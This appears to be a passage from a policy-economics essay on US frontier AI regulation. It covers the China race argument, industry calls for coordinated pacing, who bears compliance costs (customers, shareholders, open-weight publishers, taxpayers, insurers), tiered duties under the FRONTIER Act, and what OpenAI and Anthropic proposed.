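*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Castro adds that American companies would bear compliance costs while foreign developers faced fewer constraints, and that anyone could still download the foreign models. He argues that the United States would weaken its own industry without making dangerous abilities much harder to obtain.

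The usual reply is that American developers have far more computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, or four doublings. If that advantage accounts for 13 months of lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three. American developers could therefore give up half their computing power and lose about three months, roughly half of their current lead if copying remained as useful to their rivals, and a review takes away no computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar argument in 2025, putting the advantage at about tenfold, and judged the effect of safety rules "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

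This reply is convincing for a 30-day review but less so for stronger measures. The 13 months are extrapolated from how ability has grown with computation, and the separate estimate that distillation recovers half of them rests on little evidence. A 135-day suspension of one company's model would last longer than the four-month lead over open-weight models, and a licence without a deadline could delay every developer's models that long. If AI systems soon do much of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could also become worth far more than it is now.

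Decisions about chips probably matter more than either. NDTV reports that Trump has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though Beijing has avoided them, and that his administration has refrained from tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia. A government worried about losing a month to safety tests could gain more time than that by restricting chip sales.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy people who make the China argument. When she asked in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody gave her a clear answer. The people she asked also pointed to advantages that have little to do with frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for computation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to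 What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead should cover and how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance.

### Companies that ask for a common limit

More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause. The lawmakers behind the three state laws went further in September, writing in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

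Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to learn how to control them. As in Anthropic's prospectus, only the limits on the rate of progress depend on the rest of the industry joining in. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislated speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might reach critical abilities first.

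His position fits the payoff table, in which care is worthwhile only if the rival is careful too. It also fits Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can cause a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A delay shared by all developers preserves the order of launches, which benefits the leader most. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also expressed support. Self-interest explains their support less well, though an endorsement requires very little of a company.

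Chinese state media read Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as an attempt to keep China behind. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, which saw a plan "to blunt China's AI advance" and objected to a safety framework that excludes China. The newspaper also called for the United States and China to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. If China joined, the main argument against American rules would be much weaker, but each government would need a way to check that the other complied.

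Checking compliance is already difficult among American companies. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have admitted evaluators without giving them employees' full access, partly to protect intellectual property. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say whether a company has exceeded a limit on its progress. A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating has the same reason to rush as it would without a rule. A law could instead limit computation, which officials can estimate, but developers would then have a reason to seek progress that needs less of it.

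## Who would bear the cost

A developer that pays for an audit, or loses sales during a review, may pass some or all of the cost on to others by raising its prices, buying fewer chips, or dropping a project that customers were waiting for. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. The third premise of the investment argument, that developers cannot pass the burden on, is a claim about incidence.

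### How much reaches the customer

Some duties add to the cost of every answer sold. In a competitive market, the customers' share of such a cost is

customers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases. If the supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 3, customers bear 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter, of any added cost. If required monitoring adds 40 cents to the cost of a million tokens, the price therefore rises by 10 cents and sellers absorb the other 30. With the elasticities reversed, customers would pay 30 cents. The side that can adjust more easily pays less, regardless of which side is legally required to pay first.

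A developer absorbs nearly all of the cost of a duty that covers no other developer, because its customers can switch to a rival. If the duty covers every developer, customers can only pay more, use less or switch to an exempt model.

The formula fits frontier AI imperfectly because the market has few sellers. A monopolist with a constant cost per answer and a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any increase in that cost, while competing sellers with the same costs would pass on all of it.

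Sellers may also be short of chips. If their capacity is fixed, they offer the same number of answers whatever the price, so they bear any monetary cost themselves. But monitoring also uses computation. In the earlier example, a 5 percent overhead left a developer with 4.8 percent fewer answers to sell. If every developer had this overhead and the demand elasticity were 3, the smaller supply would raise the price by about 1.6 percent, so customers would bear part of the cost. Sellers' revenue would still fall by about 3 percent.

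### Why a fixed cost works differently

A yearly audit costs the same whether the developer sells a million answers or a billion. If the developer's price earned the most profit before the audit, it still does, so the developer cannot recover the fee by raising it. The fee comes out of the owners' profit.

A fixed compliance cost changes which companies enter the market. Suppose three developers share a market with $10 billion in yearly sales, and a fourth would make a profit of $15 million a year if it entered. A requirement that costs each developer $20 million a year would turn that profit into a loss, so the fourth stays out. If its entry would have cut prices by 2 percent, customers pay about $200 million a year more without it. The three existing developers receive that $200 million and spend a total of $60 million a year on compliance.

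These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the newcomer being barely profitable. A newcomer that expected to earn $500 million would enter anyway.

### Owners, customers and suppliers

Shareholders bear whatever costs the developer cannot pass on, because they get only what is left after it has paid everyone else. The loss falls on whoever owns the shares when the news arrives. If investors learn in March that a law will cost a company $1 billion, its shares lose that much value in March, and anyone who buys in April pays the lower price. Buyers in Anthropic's November share sale knew that Congress might act, so new rules will cost them money only if the rules are stricter than the sale price reflected.

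Lenders have a claim ahead of shareholders and lose money only if the developer cannot repay them. An audit fee would hardly prevent repayment, but a long suspension might if the developer had also committed to large minimum payments for computing power.

Business customers may face an interruption as well as a higher price. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June, a software company that had built its product on the model had to switch immediately and retest everything. Anthropic's accounts don't include that cost. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready, but then they have to keep testing their products on both models.

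The state laws in California and New York place no duties on these customers because both bind only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and companies that rent out computing power. But firms that use AI would gain little from a single national rulebook for developers. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note for such companies, says the June draft left state laws on the deployment and use of AI in place. It also warns that the proposals could change and reach smaller developers.

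Consumers lose when a useful product arrives late. If 10 million people would each get $5 a month more in value from a new model than they pay for it, a 30-day delay costs them $50 million. The loss is smaller if the current model does nearly the same job. A month's delay shared by all developers may be the worst kind for consumers, because they get every improvement a month later and cannot switch to a faster rival in the meantime. It may also be the kind developers mind least, since it costs each of them little more than a month's interest.

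Chip makers and data-centre owners lose if developers train less. In the earlier example, a shared 30-day delay reduced training budgets by 2.4 percent. While chips are scarce, another buyer would probably take the unused capacity, perhaps at a slightly lower price. Developers with long contracts also bear much of the loss until those contracts expire. A rule that moves investment to an exempt rival may not reduce chip sales at all, and monitoring and evaluation add to those sales. Suppliers would lose far more from a pause in all frontier training.

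### Publishers of open weights

A developer that publishes its weights can pass on very little of the cost, because anyone with the hardware can sell access to the same model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, releasing an existing model's weights can count as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish another transparency report.

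In other respects, publishers of open models may face lighter obligations. Khan notes that incident reporting, as OpenAI proposes it, depends on the developer being able to observe its model in use, so in practice it exempts open models. A law that required such monitoring would effectively ban publishing the weights. The cost would then fall largely on the universities, start-ups and hosting companies that run open models, since many of them would have to pay for closed ones.

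### Taxpayers and insurers

Taxpayers pay for government testing. The $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI comes to about 30 cents per US resident. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover only the cost of registering them, whereas New York's levy also covers the cost of reviewing their incident reports. Taxpayers would also bear the cost of independent evaluators if the government funded them, which Anthropic suggests as an alternative to the pooled fund described earlier.

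Taxpayers also bear a risk if developers have no regulatory duties, because a government may have to pay for much of the damage after a disaster. A company that expects this help has less reason to be careful, a problem known as charity hazard.

Insurance could move some of the risk back to developers. Suppose a law required $10 billion of cover, and the chance of a disaster that used all of it was 1 percent a year. The premium would be $100 million a year before the insurer's own costs and profit. A developer that convinced its insurer it had halved that chance would save $50 million a year, whether or not a disaster happened. If one did, the insurer would pay up to $10 billion. Any damage above that would fall on the developer until it ran out of money, and then on victims and taxpayers.

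Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can make the company bear part of each loss, charge more for risky behaviour, inspect, and refuse cover to a developer that ignores their conditions. Trout finds that insurers have the most scope to do this for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Companies often lack the assets to pay for such accidents, and the market does little to punish carelessness in advance.

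He does not expect suitable insurance to appear by itself, so he recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would then stay within the company. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care how the others behave. It might also let existing developers set newcomers' terms of cover, so the government would have to supervise those terms.

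Premiums would also be hard to set. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the premium in the example should be $10 million, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is right. Trout cites critics who have found insurers charging too little to win business, or encouraging customers to comply only superficially. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would presumably benefit from compulsory insurance, although it did not fund the research.

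### People who bear the risk without a duty

People outside the company also bear a cost when there are no rules. In an earlier example, a company had a 1 percent chance of causing a $400 billion disaster and could pay $100 billion of the damage. The remaining $300 billion would fall on other people, for an expected loss of $3 billion. A duty costing $20 million would save these people more than it cost if it lowered the chance by 0.007 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.993 percent. This is a very small reduction, but nobody can yet measure whether a particular audit achieves it.

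The people harmed by a model may have no connection with it. Victims of an epidemic could live in a country with no AI developers and never have used a model, whereas shareholders and customers gain from an earlier release. Rules against catastrophes also leave other losses with the people who suffer them. Khan observes that OpenAI's definition of safety omits fraud, discrimination and lost jobs.

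### Do the rules protect incumbents?

A duty that costs $20 million a year equals 2 percent of AI spending for a company that spends $1 billion and 0.2 percent for one that spends $10 billion, so the smaller company gives up ten times as large a share. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal as a "tollbooth" for start-ups that try to reach the frontier.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties rise with size. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not start-ups. To test the claim that duties rise with size, the table uses invented costs of $1 million, $10 million and $20 million a year for the three tiers. For the upper two tiers, yearly spending is set at a third of the bill's 36-month limits. For the lowest tier,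 it is the chip cost of one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

| Smallest developer in the tier | Yearly spending | $20 million duty for everyone | Duty that rises by tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $140 million | 14% | 0.7% |
| Large developer | $333 million | 6% | 3% |
| Very large developer | $3.3 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The tiers remove most of the burden from the smallest company. The middle company still pays a share five times that of the smallest company in the top tier, but even 3 percent is a minor obstacle compared with the cost of training. A start-up that can raise $1 billion for models can probably raise another $10 million a year for audits.

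Other parts of the bill could do more to protect incumbents. A company that became a large developer after the first year would have 90 days to publish a framework, put it into practice and hire an auditor. It could start earlier, since it would see its spending approach the limit, but an incumbent would already have done all three.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day is also the same for companies of every size. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is more than the smallest company classed as a large developer spends on development in a year, but only about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's operating costs. Anthropic's proposal would instead scale penalties with a company's worldwide revenue.

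A shortage of assessors could hurt challengers too. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, raises the possibility that a new laboratory could run out of money before meeting its duties if only a few firms were qualified to assess it. As the newsletter acknowledges, the bill requires a licensed verifier only for the very largest developers. This duty also doesn't begin until a year after the Commerce Department has licensed a verifier with room for a client. But licensed verifiers and ordinary auditors will recruit from the same small group of specialists. If the largest companies hire most of them, audits will cost everybody else more.

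The claim about incumbents is therefore weak as an objection to the direct cost of the tiered bills, but stronger as a warning about deadlines, flat penalties and the shortage of auditors. Congress could address all three without removing any safety duties.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI wants the government to evaluate models without having a veto, and it wants a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* asks for rules that reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". One of the company's top executives has since endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

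OpenAI would gain a single set of rules and avoid the risk that an agency refuses a release. Amuse on X reports that OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act while Representative Gottheimer, who argued that private audits were not enough, was pressing for mandatory government review. Such a review could cost a large developer far more than an audit. OpenAI's own proposal would still require the company to publish government evaluators' findings and would leave it liable for severe harm.

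Anthropic asked for more, including a way to block dangerous models. It would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. Even then, developers that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law. As a leading developer publicly committed to safety, Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to match precautions it already takes. But revenue-based penalties and continuing liability would expose it more than most of those rivals.

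Other companies and groups objected for different reasons. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft. According to Saxena, the plan to override state laws drew the most opposition. Some critics wanted to keep stricter rules, so opposition to the draft is poor evidence that its duties were too expensive. The trade group CCIA has argued for one national rulebook, which would spare technology companies from having to meet several sets of requirements. Start-ups would gain from higher thresholds, and publishers of open weights would gain from rules that do not assume they control every copy.

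Saxena also quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who says both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed a bill that would create them.

These interests do not show why anyone took a position, since a company could ask for audits either because it fears its own models or because it wants to burden its rivals. A proposal is better evidence of concern about safety when it would cost the company making it more than it would cost competitors, as Anthropic's proposed revenue-based penalties might. OpenAI's promise to protect start-ups is harder to judge because, as Khan notes, the company's blueprint sets no threshold and does not specify who would pay for compliance.
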